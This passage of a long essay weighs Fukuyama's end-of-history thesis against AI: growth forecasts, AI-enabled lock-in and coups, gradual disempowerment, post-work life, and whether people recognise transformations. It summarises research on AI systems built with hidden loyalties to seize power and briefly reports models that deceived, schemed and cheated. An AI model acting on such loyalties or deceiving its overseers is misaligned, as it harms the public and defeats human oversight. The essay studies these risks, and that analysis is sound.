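An upbringing among others does not guarantee mutual recognition. In human history, masters and slaves had the same kind of mind and learned their norms in the same way, yet the masters treated the slaves as things. For Hegel, people reached mutual recognition only after a very long struggle. Hammond also took language models' trouble with reasoning in early 2024 as a sign that reasoning depends on interaction with others. That evidence is weaker now, because models have since learned to reason at length on their own.

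### The case for slower change

Fukuyama thinks AI is dangerous, but he doubts it will transform economies as fast as its makers expect. His October 2025 essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* describes a talk by an engineer from a leading AI company, who said that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the mental abilities of a human being, would soon bring clean water to poor cities. Fukuyama objected that everybody already knows what a good water system looks like. Residents do not want to pay more for water, workers at the water authority do not want to lose their jobs, and shopkeepers do not want the street dug up. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at high prices, and they will fight anyone who lays a pipe. A machine could understand these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them.

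He gave two further reasons. Designers of physical objects have to build them, watch them fail and try again, and he thought no intelligence could simulate the material world well enough to skip this. He also thought the planet lacks the resources for very fast growth. An economy growing by 10 per cent a year becomes more than a hundred times larger in fifty years, while one growing by 3 per cent becomes between four and five times larger.

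In *What AI Hypists Miss* (March 2026), as summarised in You On AI Field Guide's *The Three Circles of Policy*, Fukuyama divides policymaking into identifying a problem, working out the best solution and putting it into practice. He argues that AI speeds up the first two steps but does little for the third, which depends on trust and negotiation.

This is hard to reconcile with his fear of delegation. If people hand too much authority to machines, machines will do the negotiating and enforcing, and the third task will not stay in human hands. His 1992 book raises another difficulty. He explained there that the Japanese gave up their samurai because American naval guns left them no choice. A government that expects its rivals to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a similar reason to override its water authority. Even under that pressure, though, the Japanese needed a couple of decades and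 a civil war to make the change.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic measures, not a separate species. The term includes major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They present this view as a description of AI today, a forecast for the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

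Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on separating what AI can do from how far people have put it to use. Factory owners gained little at first from electric motors, because they used them to turn the same long shafts that steam engines had turned. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains from AI to come slowly too, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Their comparison leaves out that AI, unlike an electric motor, may be able to help people redesign their work around it.

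### Could growth explode?

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy argued in a 2021 report that AI could plausibly raise world economic growth to 30 per cent a year or more. The argument starts from a standard formula for output, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is a number between 0 and 1. A firm that doubles its machines but not its workers gets less than twice the output. Because nobody can manufacture workers, growth in rich countries has depended on slow improvements in technology.

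If machines can do all the work, factories can produce labour (L) like any other good. Output is then roughly A·K, where A is productivity and K is the stock of machines, so doubling the machines doubles output. Suppose a year's output is worth a third of the stock of machines and their owners reinvest a quarter of it. The stock then grows by about 8 per cent a year before wear and tear. This growth is fast but steady as long as A is constant. It becomes explosive because the new machines include researchers, whose discoveries raise A. If A doubles, reinvesting the same share of output makes the stock grow by about 17 per cent a year, which pays for still more researchers.

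Against this, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones pointed out in 2017 that growth may be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve. If AI made nine-tenths of the work on a new drug instantaneous but the remaining clinical trial took as long as ever, the drug would arrive no more than ten times sooner. Fukuyama's pipes and gangs are bottlenecks of this kind.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine such objections. They found most unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth, because regulation and physical bottlenecks might hold it back. That seems right. The formula shows what would follow if machines could replace people in every task, and Fukuyama's examples are reasons to think that the last few tasks will take much longer to automate than the others. His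 point about resources is weaker, because economists measure growth in value, and a better medicine can be worth far more than an old one without using more land or water.

### The evidence of late 2026

In his October 2025 essay Fukuyama cited writers such as Erik Larson, who argued that language models can sift existing knowledge but lack the speculative insight that real discovery requires. AI has since made such discoveries in mathematics. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in November 2026, in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, that OpenAI had released an AI proof that the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In December the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described how a model at Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades, by constructing a counterexample. The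 first proof builds largely on human work, as most discoveries do.

Proofs are also the most favorable case for AI, because mathematicians don't need official approval to produce them and a computer can check them immediately. These discoveries therefore refute Larson's doubt but not Fukuyama's argument about water, which already assumes that AI would find the answer.

AI research falls between mathematics and waterworks, since it needs both ideas and expensive experiments. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company credited its newest model's unusually good results to more computing power and organisational investment. This is what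 Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Within weeks, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in November. Things may have changed quickly, or he may have been describing the same facts more generously. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it contains measurements and the interview does not.

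The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reads the situation differently. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all the authors expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. This is weak support for a forecast about nearly everything people do, and Google's figures suggest otherwise, though a speed-up might well appear at one lab first.

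AI has had little visible effect on the labour market so far. HRD America reported in December that American unemployment stood at 4.0 per cent in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and employers had shed 6,000 jobs. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports the bank's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. The bank also estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above trend. AI's true effect on jobs could be smaller than the layoff count suggests, since companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. It could also be larger, since the count leaves out people whom companies never hired because of AI. Even several times as many job losses would be far from Karnofsky's standard,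 under which AI could do the work of most full-time jobs.

These figures are evidence against the view that capable AI would eliminate office jobs immediately. They are less useful for deciding between the two main views, because believers in explosive growth also expect people to keep their jobs until machines can do nearly all of the tasks involved. The forecast for 2027 is a better test because it has a date. If the labs still depend on their best researchers at the end of that year, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the step its later predictions depend on. If they do not, Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that change within a laboratory does not show how fast the wider economy will change. But they will have to explain why millions of tireless AI researchers could not make adoption faster than it was with electric motors, which factory owners took decades to rearrange.

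## AI as a permanent end of history

Some people who expect AI to transform the world soon also think it could be the last thing to do so. A government that gained a lasting advantage from AI might keep it for good, because AI could remove the means people have used to replace governments. Fukuyama's thesis was about a final ideal, a form of government that people would have no good reason to leave. But a form of government may also last only because nobody can change it, which is stasis. An observer might find it hard to tell the two apart, since politics would be equally quiet in both.

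### An "eternal 1991"

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei described how AI might bring about the end of history that Fukuyama had proposed. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company that would do some of the work he recommends. He acknowledged that liberal democracy had not finally triumphed and that trade had not liberalised China, as American officials had once expected. He thought AI would strongly favour better health and less poverty, but he saw no comparable reason for it to favour democracy, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He therefore thought democracies would have to secure that triumph themselves.

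In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies secures its supply of computer chips, builds AI quickly and keeps chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It uses its lead to gain military superiority. It also offers the benefits of AI to any country that supports its strategy, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s under its Atoms for Peace programme. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they would do better to stop competing and take the same offer. Amodei called the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

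Military superiority would not free people in China or Russia, so Amodei also needed a reason to expect change inside those countries. He thought that healthier and better-educated people would want more say in government, and that democracies might provide AI services that censors could not block. Dictators survive partly because people who hate them do not know how many others feel the same. Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, has written about ways to overcome this ignorance, and Amodei imagined everyone carrying an AI system that could do so better than Popović.

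Corr (2025), who supports the plan in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, would offer Beijing the benefits only if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. In this account, AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and Chinese citizens would build a movement for democracy. But the Chinese government can see that the coalition offering it medicines and economic growth also means to help its citizens replace it, so it would have good reason to refuse and build its own AI.

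It might also provoke a war, because a government that expects to become permanently inferior may decide to fight while it still can. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which other countries see one country's defensive step as a threat. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

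Amodei has since become more worried about the democracies themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wanted to deny chips to China, but he ranked democracies second among the possible abusers of AI, after the Chinese Communist Party, and also listed AI companies. Governments have usually needed many people's cooperation to turn an army or a spy service on their own citizens, but a handful of people might be able to operate an army of drones. He added that the American government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and identify disloyal citizens. He wanted democracies to rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own people.

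In the same essay, Amodei suggested that autocracy might become unacceptable in an age of powerful AI, just as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. This resembles Fukuyama's view, but the reasoning is nearly the opposite: Fukuyama expected autocracies to fail because they leave people dissatisfied, while Amodei fears that with AI they would work too well, and that their subjects could never escape. His fear is an excellent reason to prevent autocracies, but the comparison with feudalism doesn't make them any more likely to disappear.

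He has also changed his mind about speed. In January he called it "fundamentally untenable" to slow AI substantially, partly because authoritarian countries would keep developing it. By September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. The plan of 2024 depended on building AI quickly. A coalition with a long lead could slow down, but doing so would use up the lead that was supposed to make its victory permanent.

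Even if the plan succeeded, it would not by itself show that liberal democracy is the best form of government. Gat objected to Fukuyama that the democracies won the world wars because they were the larger side, and a similar objection would apply to a victory won with better chips. It would be better evidence if people who could read and say what they liked then chose democracy for themselves.

### How a regime could stop ageing

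An advantage in AI could serve a dictatorship just as well. Lock-in is the usual term for institutions or values becoming extremely hard to change for a very long time. Many rulers have wanted this, but regimes have always depended on people, who die, disobey and have to be paid. Franco's system barely outlived him. Louis XVI summoned the Estates General in 1789 because he had run out of money, and the meeting led to a revolution. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

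In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could remove these weaknesses. They start with the problem of succession. A founder can leave a constitution, but later generations will reinterpret it. With advanced AI, the founder could leave a mind that shares his aims and can say how they apply to cases he never considered. This might be an AI system or, if the technology allows, a digital copy of the founder's brain.

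Such a mind would consist of digital data, which computers can preserve almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a probability p = 0.001 of being corrupted in a year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are corrupted, which has a probability of 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million. With five copies, the probability of a wrong majority is about one in a hundred million. A regime could store the copies far apart so that no earthquake or war would destroy them all.

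The regime also needs officials who carry out its aims. AI systems could do the work of police, soldiers and administrators without trying to take power themselves. They might change as they learned from experience, so the regime would regularly compare them with the stored original and replace any that had drifted. It would then face only threats from outside. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it would be technically possible for it to pursue its aims for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They did not claim that anyone would set one up.

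The later paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways someone might get into that position. In each, orders no longer go to people who might refuse them. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally, developers could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government then adopts, or a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI.

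### Rivals, faults and changing values

Competition is the most obvious obstacle to lock-in. A regime that never changes its aims or methods will fall behind rivals that do, so it can stay the same only if it has no serious rivals. That is why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assumed an agreement among most of the world's powers. But rivalry may not help the people who live under these regimes. Amodei points out that several autocratic blocs could compete indefinitely, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while each used its own AI to control its own population. Leo Strauss feared that no one could escape a tyrannical world state, but people could not escape a group of separate tyrannies either if all of them guarded their borders well enough.

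Technical failure is a more serious objection than the arithmetic about copies implies, because that arithmetic assumes that copies fail independently, whereas a design fault would be present in all of them. Developers also don't yet know how to give an AI system exactly the aims they want. Amodei describes the training of AI as "more an art than a science" and reports that models have deceived people, schemed and cheated. A dictator whose AI police occasionally followed aims of their own would still have disloyal officials, and more dangerous ones than before. Progress in making AI do what its owners intend would therefore also make lock-in easier.

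The regime's values might also drift, even if the original record of them survived intact. A founder may have ordered the state to protect "the nation" without saying whether that includes people with engineered genes or digital copies of citizens. A stored mind could answer such questions, but it might change its views if it kept learning and would understand the world less and less if it stopped. A regime without rivals could tolerate much of this incompetence, so this objection also depends largely on competition.

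Karnofsky, who defined transformative AI, argues that this could be the most important century in history, partly because societies formed in it might stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that argument and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since made the case more carefully, but nobody has experience of an institution that lasts a million years. A shorter lock-in requires much less, and a dictatorship that could watch everyone, do without soldiers and survive its founder might last for centuries even if its values slowly changed.

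Lock-in would work equally well for almost any set of values, so it is a form of stasis rather than a final ideal. Kojève's final state was supposed to stop changing because its citizens were satisfied, but a locked-in regime would stop changing even if its citizens were dissatisfied, and they would have no way to show their dissatisfaction.

### States that no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without a sudden advance in AI, and without anyone planning to take and keep power, as lock-in usually requires. People deliberately steer governments and markets when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But governments and firms also look after people because they cannot function without them. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

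Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for more than a century. Firms make what people want because workers spend their wages, and governments benefit from a healthy and educated population because they tax its earnings. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, most of this money will no longer go to workers. Governments will raise their revenue from AI profits and, like the rulers of some oil states, have little need to consult taxpayers. They will also need fewer human police and soldiers, who can now refuse to fire on a crowd. Each step looks sensible at the time, and firms and states that hold back lose ground to those that go ahead.

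Sufficiently capable AI would invalidate a premise of the first of Fukuyama's two explanations of history's direction. He argued that science makes societies alike because a state that wants wealth and safety needs engineers, schools and a mobile workforce. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. With such AI, science would still accumulate and states would still have to use it, but they could do so without educating or employing most of their people.

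Fukuyama's other explanation, the desire for recognition, would still apply, because people without jobs would still want respect. But they would have much less power to demand it. In Kojève's story, the slave eventually wins because the master depends on his work and because working gives him skills the master lacks. If machines did the work, the master would not need the slave, and the slave would not gain those skills. Amodei thinks democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and he similarly worries that its social contract may stop working if that need disappears.

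Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing the profits of AI and sharing them out, would only move the problem. People who live on state payments depend completely on a state that does not depend on them, so the state would gain the economic leverage they had lost.

Democracies spend enormous sums on pensioners, who do little paid work and hardly ever serve as soldiers, because pensioners vote. Norway has also stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. These cases show that a government can go on serving people it does not need if strong institutions are already in place, but not that it would do so if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position. Today's pensioners have working relatives, and working voters expect to grow old themselves. The Norwegian state still needs Norwegian workers.

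The argument therefore implies a more immediate danger for people living in autocracies than for citizens of established democracies, who could vote to protect their position while their votes still counted. This is a particular problem for Fukuyama, who relied on modernisation to bring democracy to countries that do not yet have it. If China no longer needed a large educated middle class, it could become far richer without creating the people who were supposed to demand a share in government.

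Kulveit and colleagues expect that under gradual disempowerment, markets and culture would change faster than people could follow. People would have little influence over events. This would be neither stasis nor an end of history in Fukuyama's sense.

### Nothing left to do

Suppose instead that everything goes well. Nick Bostrom, who defended human enhancement against Fukuyama, asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what people would do in a "solved world", where there is peace and plenty for all and machines can do everything better than humans can. He thinks the loss of jobs is the shallow part of the problem. Aristocrats had no jobs and filled their days with sport, study and their families. In a solved world these activities would lose much of their point too. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill had the same effect, or to study if a machine could put knowledge straight into the brain. Even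 parents might know that a robot would look after their child better.

Bostrom still thinks people would have much to live for. They could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and take it in things that deserve attention, such as beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake, or adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Kojève's Japanese nobles had already tried something similar with their tea ceremonies. Other people can also give us purposes that no machine can take over. If someone promised a dying friend to tend her garden himself, having a robot do it would not fulfil the promise.

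When Walker described a world in which machines did all the useful work and everyone lived on a universal basic income, Fukuyama rejected the premise. He replied that such an income would never be tenable because people take their dignity from work. In his view, they see their pay as a measure of their use to society, and being paid merely for existing does not make them feel good about themselves. He also doubted that work would run out, noting that billionaires could stay in bed but still get up and look for more to do. He took this to show that no amount of wealth is ever enough.

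The point about desire does not help human workers much. As Walker objected, people may go on wanting more, but nobody will pay a person to make what AI can supply much more cheaply. Fukuyama's best reply would be that some of what people want is other people's effort. People still watch human chess champions, even though computers have beaten the best players for decades. But audiences seem unlikely to provide a living for everyone, since most people are not champions at anything.

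Two trials of cash payments provide some evidence about dignity. In an American trial organised by the research group OpenResearch, a thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group and mostly used the time for leisure. Their mental health improved at first, but the effect soon faded. In a German trial that ended in 2024, just over a hundred people received €1,200 a month. They worked as much as before and said they were more satisfied with their lives. These results count against the idea that free money humiliates people, but most recipients kept their jobs, so the trials are weak evidence about money as a replacement for work.

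Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues addressed that question more directly in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), a study of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had very little chance of paid work. The researchers paid some refugees to do a simple job and gave others a similar sum without requiring work. The job improved people's well-being considerably more than the money did, and about two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working without pay. This strongly supports Fukuyama's claim that people want more from work than an income.

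It leaves open whether they want the work itself or the standing that comes with it. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed people in Germany became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although little else about their lives had changed. They were no longer expected to have a job. If nobody were expected to work, unemployment might hurt much less. Amodei hopes for something like this when he writes that society must break the link between economic value and self-worth. But someone who had never been needed could not say, as pensioners usually can, that they had done their share. Fukuyama's "never" is too strong, though the change might not be easy.

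Fukuyama's remark about work is also a problem for his own thesis. In 1992 he argued that liberal democracy satisfies the desire for recognition by giving everyone equal rights. If people also need to be useful, then citizens could have equal rights and still feel worthless, and AI might put most of them in that position. That would mean liberal democracy has always depended on an economy that happened to need people's work.

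A solved world might avoid this by changing what people want. Bostrom expects that technology could abolish boredom, and presumably it could abolish wounded pride too. But a government with any principles could then make its subjects content by altering their brains, so their contentment would no longer be evidence that it governs well. Nietzsche's last man, who is content because he has lost any standard by which to judge himself, would be the extreme case. In any case, Bostrom's solved world is a way of living that could exist under several forms of government.

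Of these futures, only Amodei's democratic one could be a final ideal, and only if citizens could still reject it. Their continued support would be evidence for democracy because they could have withdrawn it. If AI left them unable to choose anything else, the "eternal 1991" would be another form of lock-in, though more benign than most.

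## Whether people living through a transformation can recognise it

Anyone who predicts that AI will restart history, or end it for good, is judging their own age while living in it. Hegel thought that philosophers understand an age only as it ends, which would make such judgements premature. Nietzsche complained that people who believe they have come late to history become spectators. Cowen thinks that people who have lived in a sheltered time cannot truly imagine upheaval. Hegel's claim is about what people can know, Nietzsche's is about what they do, and Cowen's is about what they can imagine, so the evidence for each is different.

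### What nobody could have written in 1618

The American philosopher Arthur Danto turned Hegel's thought into an argument. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) he imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows and records everything as it happens, including what people are thinking. In May 1618 this chronicler could have recorded the revolt in Prague, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that depended on what people did over the next thirty years. Historians routinely describe events in terms of what came later, so even a perfect witness would miss much of what they say about an event.

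Danto was right that nobody can know the full significance of an event when it happens, but people can make a well-founded guess. Nobody in July 1789 could foresee everything that would follow from the storming of the Bastille, yet within days many people in France saw it as a legitimate act of revolution. A transformation also takes decades, and someone halfway through it can compare the present with what they remember. Danto's argument is therefore a weak reason to doubt that people can notice a change already under way, though it is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know what AI will finally mean.

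### When experience stops being a guide

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck thought that Europeans had noticed a transformation while living through it. In the essays in *Futures Past* (1979), he compared people's experience with their expectations. For most peasants the two nearly coincided, because farming changed so slowly that a grandparent's life was a good guide to a grandchild's. Their larger hopes were for the next world, where no event could disappoint them. Between about 1750 and 1850, people increasingly expected a future unlike anything they had experienced, and many felt that time itself was speeding up. If Koselleck was right, people can recognise that their age is changing long before it ends. But they recognise it partly because the past has stopped being a reliable guide, so they have less to go on in predicting what comes next.

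People who believed in progress expected the future to grow out of the past, since a freer humanity would still be humanity. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), the historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon argues that since the Second World War people have increasingly expected changes without that continuity, such as nuclear war, a ruined climate or machines more intelligent than their makers. Such machines would not be a later stage of human history in the way that modern Europeans were, for Hegel, a later stage than the Greeks.

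Simon describes what people expect, and those expectations may be mistaken. His examples still count against Cowen, because people in peaceful and prosperous countries have imagined upheaval constantly and in detail. Cowen could reply that watching a film about a catastrophe does not prepare anyone to live through one. That is probably true, but it is narrower than the claim that people cannot imagine one.

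### The economists who expected growth to stop

The industrial revolution is the best-known case of people failing to recognise a transformation as they lived through it. The historian E. A. Wrigley noted that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the time, all expected growth to level off. They reasoned from the scarcity of land, which supplied food, wool, timber, leather and much of the fuel. As the population grew, farmers would have to cultivate poorer soil, and each extra worker would add less to the harvest. Profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest.

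This was sound reasoning about an economy that depended on each year's plant growth. Coal removed the limit by giving people energy that had accumulated over millions of years. Wrigley estimated that by 1850 England and Wales would have needed forests covering one and a half times their area to get as much heat from wood as they got from coal. In his view, the economists' theory ruled out a change that was already happening.

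Other people recognised much of the industrial revolution as it happened. In 1829 the essayist Thomas Carlyle named his time the "Mechanical Age", described machines taking over the weaver's shuttle, and observed that the new wealth was widening the gap between rich and poor. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed a mechanical computer, toured factories and concluded in 1832 that science would increase human power over nature at an ever faster rate. By 1845 Friedrich Engels was comparing the industrial revolution in England with the political revolution in France.

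People still quote Carlyle and Babbage on machines partly because they turned out to be right. A fair count would include everyone who announced a transformation that never came, such as Joachim's followers, who expected one in 1260, or the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who predicted in 1954 that electricity would become "too cheap to meter". Carlyle also had the advantage of writing later. Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* half a century before him, in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engine went into commercial use. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley have estimated that British output per person grew by only about half a per cent a year, or less, until around 1830. Ricardo, who died in 1823, had little general enrichment to observe.

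Ricardo's career is also evidence against Nietzsche's claim. Ricardo believed that growth must eventually end, and this gave him a reason to campaign for free imports of grain, because cheap food would postpone the end. Nietzsche's claim fits better when people believe that nothing they do can make a difference.

### Two million diplomatic cables

A better test would score every judgement people made at the time, including those since forgotten. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) came close to this. The researchers took 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies sent between 1973 and 1979, most of them about routine matters such as officials' travel. To estimate how important each cable had seemed at the time, they combined 22 pieces of information attached to it, such as its level of secrecy and whether the sender had marked it for the president's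 attention. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of these cables for the official record of American foreign policy, and the researchers treated those as the cables that had proved historically important.

The senders' labels did contain some information. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned the main events of the period, such as the Iranian revolution. The score worked well at separating the cables the historians had chosen from an equal number of others, but it did much worse on the full set. For 1979, even with the best possible cut-off, it picked out 770 cables, of which the historians had chosen only 17, and it missed 151 others that they had chosen. Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American that he saw in this "a kind of narcissism of the present".

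The researchers then built a stand-in for Danto's chronicler. They trained a program on the text and labels of the cables from 1973 to 1978, and on which of those cables historians had chosen, then tested it on the cables from 1979. Of the 200 cables it picked out, 27 were ones the historians had chosen. An administrative message about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people was among the historians' choices that the program ranked lowest, though scholars now see it as part of the history of gay rights. Nobody in 1979 could have used this program, because it had learned from choices that historians made much later.

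Risi, Sharma and colleagues conclude that Danto was substantively correct, but their figures also allow a more hopeful reading. Historians chose about one in 1,900 of all the cables from 1979, but one in 45 of those that their senders' labels marked as most important, which is about forty times the overall rate. Most cables that seemed important were left out of the record, mainly because historians chose so few cables of any kind. The program's errors also look less serious given that 83 of its 173 wrong picks were about the same subjects as its right ones.

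This is a good reason to discount claims that the latest AI product is historic, because companies release so many. It has less bearing on whether AI as a whole will matter, since that is one judgement about a development lasting decades rather than a choice among thousands of documents. The labels are also an imperfect record of what the senders thought, because a diplomat may have marked a cable urgent only because someone had to answer it by morning.

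### The end of history illusion

Psychologists have studied a failure of imagination similar to the one Cowen describes, but in how people see their own lives. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) recruited 7,519 adults through the website of a French television programme and gave them a short personality questionnaire. They then asked some to answer as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that both concerned the same decade of life. Across the whole age range, people expected to change less than the older group remembered changing.

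The researchers found the same pattern for values and for preferences such as favourite music. In another study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, while others said they would pay $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier perform that week. The researchers suggested that people may be reluctant to expect change because they like themselves as they are, and that they may also mistake the difficulty of imagining a change for a sign that it is unlikely.

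Critics doubted that this was an error. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, whose argument Berreby reported in Big Think, pointed out that failing to predict any particular change is different from denying that there will be one. If someone has a one-in-three chance of changing each of five preferences, "the same" is the best prediction for each, yet the chance that at least one will change is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, applied the same reasoning to personality, where someone may expect to change without knowing in which direction. The researchers had partly dealt with this by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, as a person, and the gap between reported and predicted change remained.

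Jarrett's main complaint was that nobody had followed the same people over time. Quoidbach and his colleagues had compared their results with an American survey that tested 3,808 people twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the Americans' two sets of answers scored 0.52. In the French sample, remembered change scored 0.51 and predicted change 0.65, which suggests that the memories were roughly accurate and that people predicted too little change. However, the two surveys used different questionnaires.

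Later studies did follow the same people over time. *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) looked at 2,390 Americans who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years' time. Nine years later, 36 per cent had expected too little change, 38 per cent had been right and 26 per cent had expected too much. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) analysed the same survey and did find the illusion. It compared people to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height hardly varies although each lift is always moving. *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) accepted that people had predicted an average change of 0.82 points up or down and experienced one of 0.97. But it replied that the direction of change matters, and that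 people under sixty had mostly expected more improvement than they got.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) help to reconcile these results in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*. They followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average the students predicted too little change, mainly because they did not expect to get worse. In the year-long study, students whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of about 4 points on a 100-point scale but dropped by 12. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of 8 and gained 13.

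Some of the apparent change in all these studies is probably noise. When Molouki and her colleagues gave their shorter questionnaire to another group twice in two weeks, the answers correlated at only about 0.8, although personalities can hardly have changed in that time. People who predict their future ratings and give their current ones in one sitting are in the same mood for both, but people who rate themselves years apart are not, so actual change will look larger than predicted change even if people predict well. The illusion is probably real but smaller than it first seemed.

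It may also be specific to personality. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else, but in records of 166,971 people in four countries, traits changed about as much as income or life satisfaction, and often more.

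### From one life to a whole society

These studies would support Cowen only if people misjudged society in the way they misjudge themselves, and there are good reasons to doubt this. A society can be transformed while its members' personalities stay the same, or stay much the same while its members change, as in the skyscraper example. According to SciTechDaily, the psychologist Leaf Van Boven observed that people who expect to change little themselves don't expect the same of others. One suggested cause is that people expect to stay as they are because they are pleased with themselves, but few are so pleased with society. Difficulty in imagining change could affect both kinds of prediction, so that part of the comparison may hold.

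Research on exponential growth comes closer to the question about AI, because it concerns processes in the outside world. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. If the growth continued, the answer would be about 22,000. In such tasks, two-thirds of participants often gave less than a tenth of the right figure. Explaining exponential growth did not help, and neither did everyday experience of growing quantities. This last result is a problem for Cowen, because if experience does not correct the error, people who have lived through rapid change may judge it no better than people sheltered from it.

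The error can also affect what people do. In 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to think the coronavirus was spreading roughly linearly, and that correcting this mistake increased support for social distancing. This is some evidence for Nietzsche's view, since people who underestimate a change may also do less about it.

But these experiments test arithmetic more than foresight. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants only had to continue a pattern, whereas in real life the hard part is knowing whether the pattern will continue. An epidemic, for example, slows as it runs out of people to infect. Someone who extends a curve of AI progress may be correcting for the common tendency to underestimate exponential growth, or may be overlooking a limit, and the experiments cannot show which.

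### How well people have forecast AI

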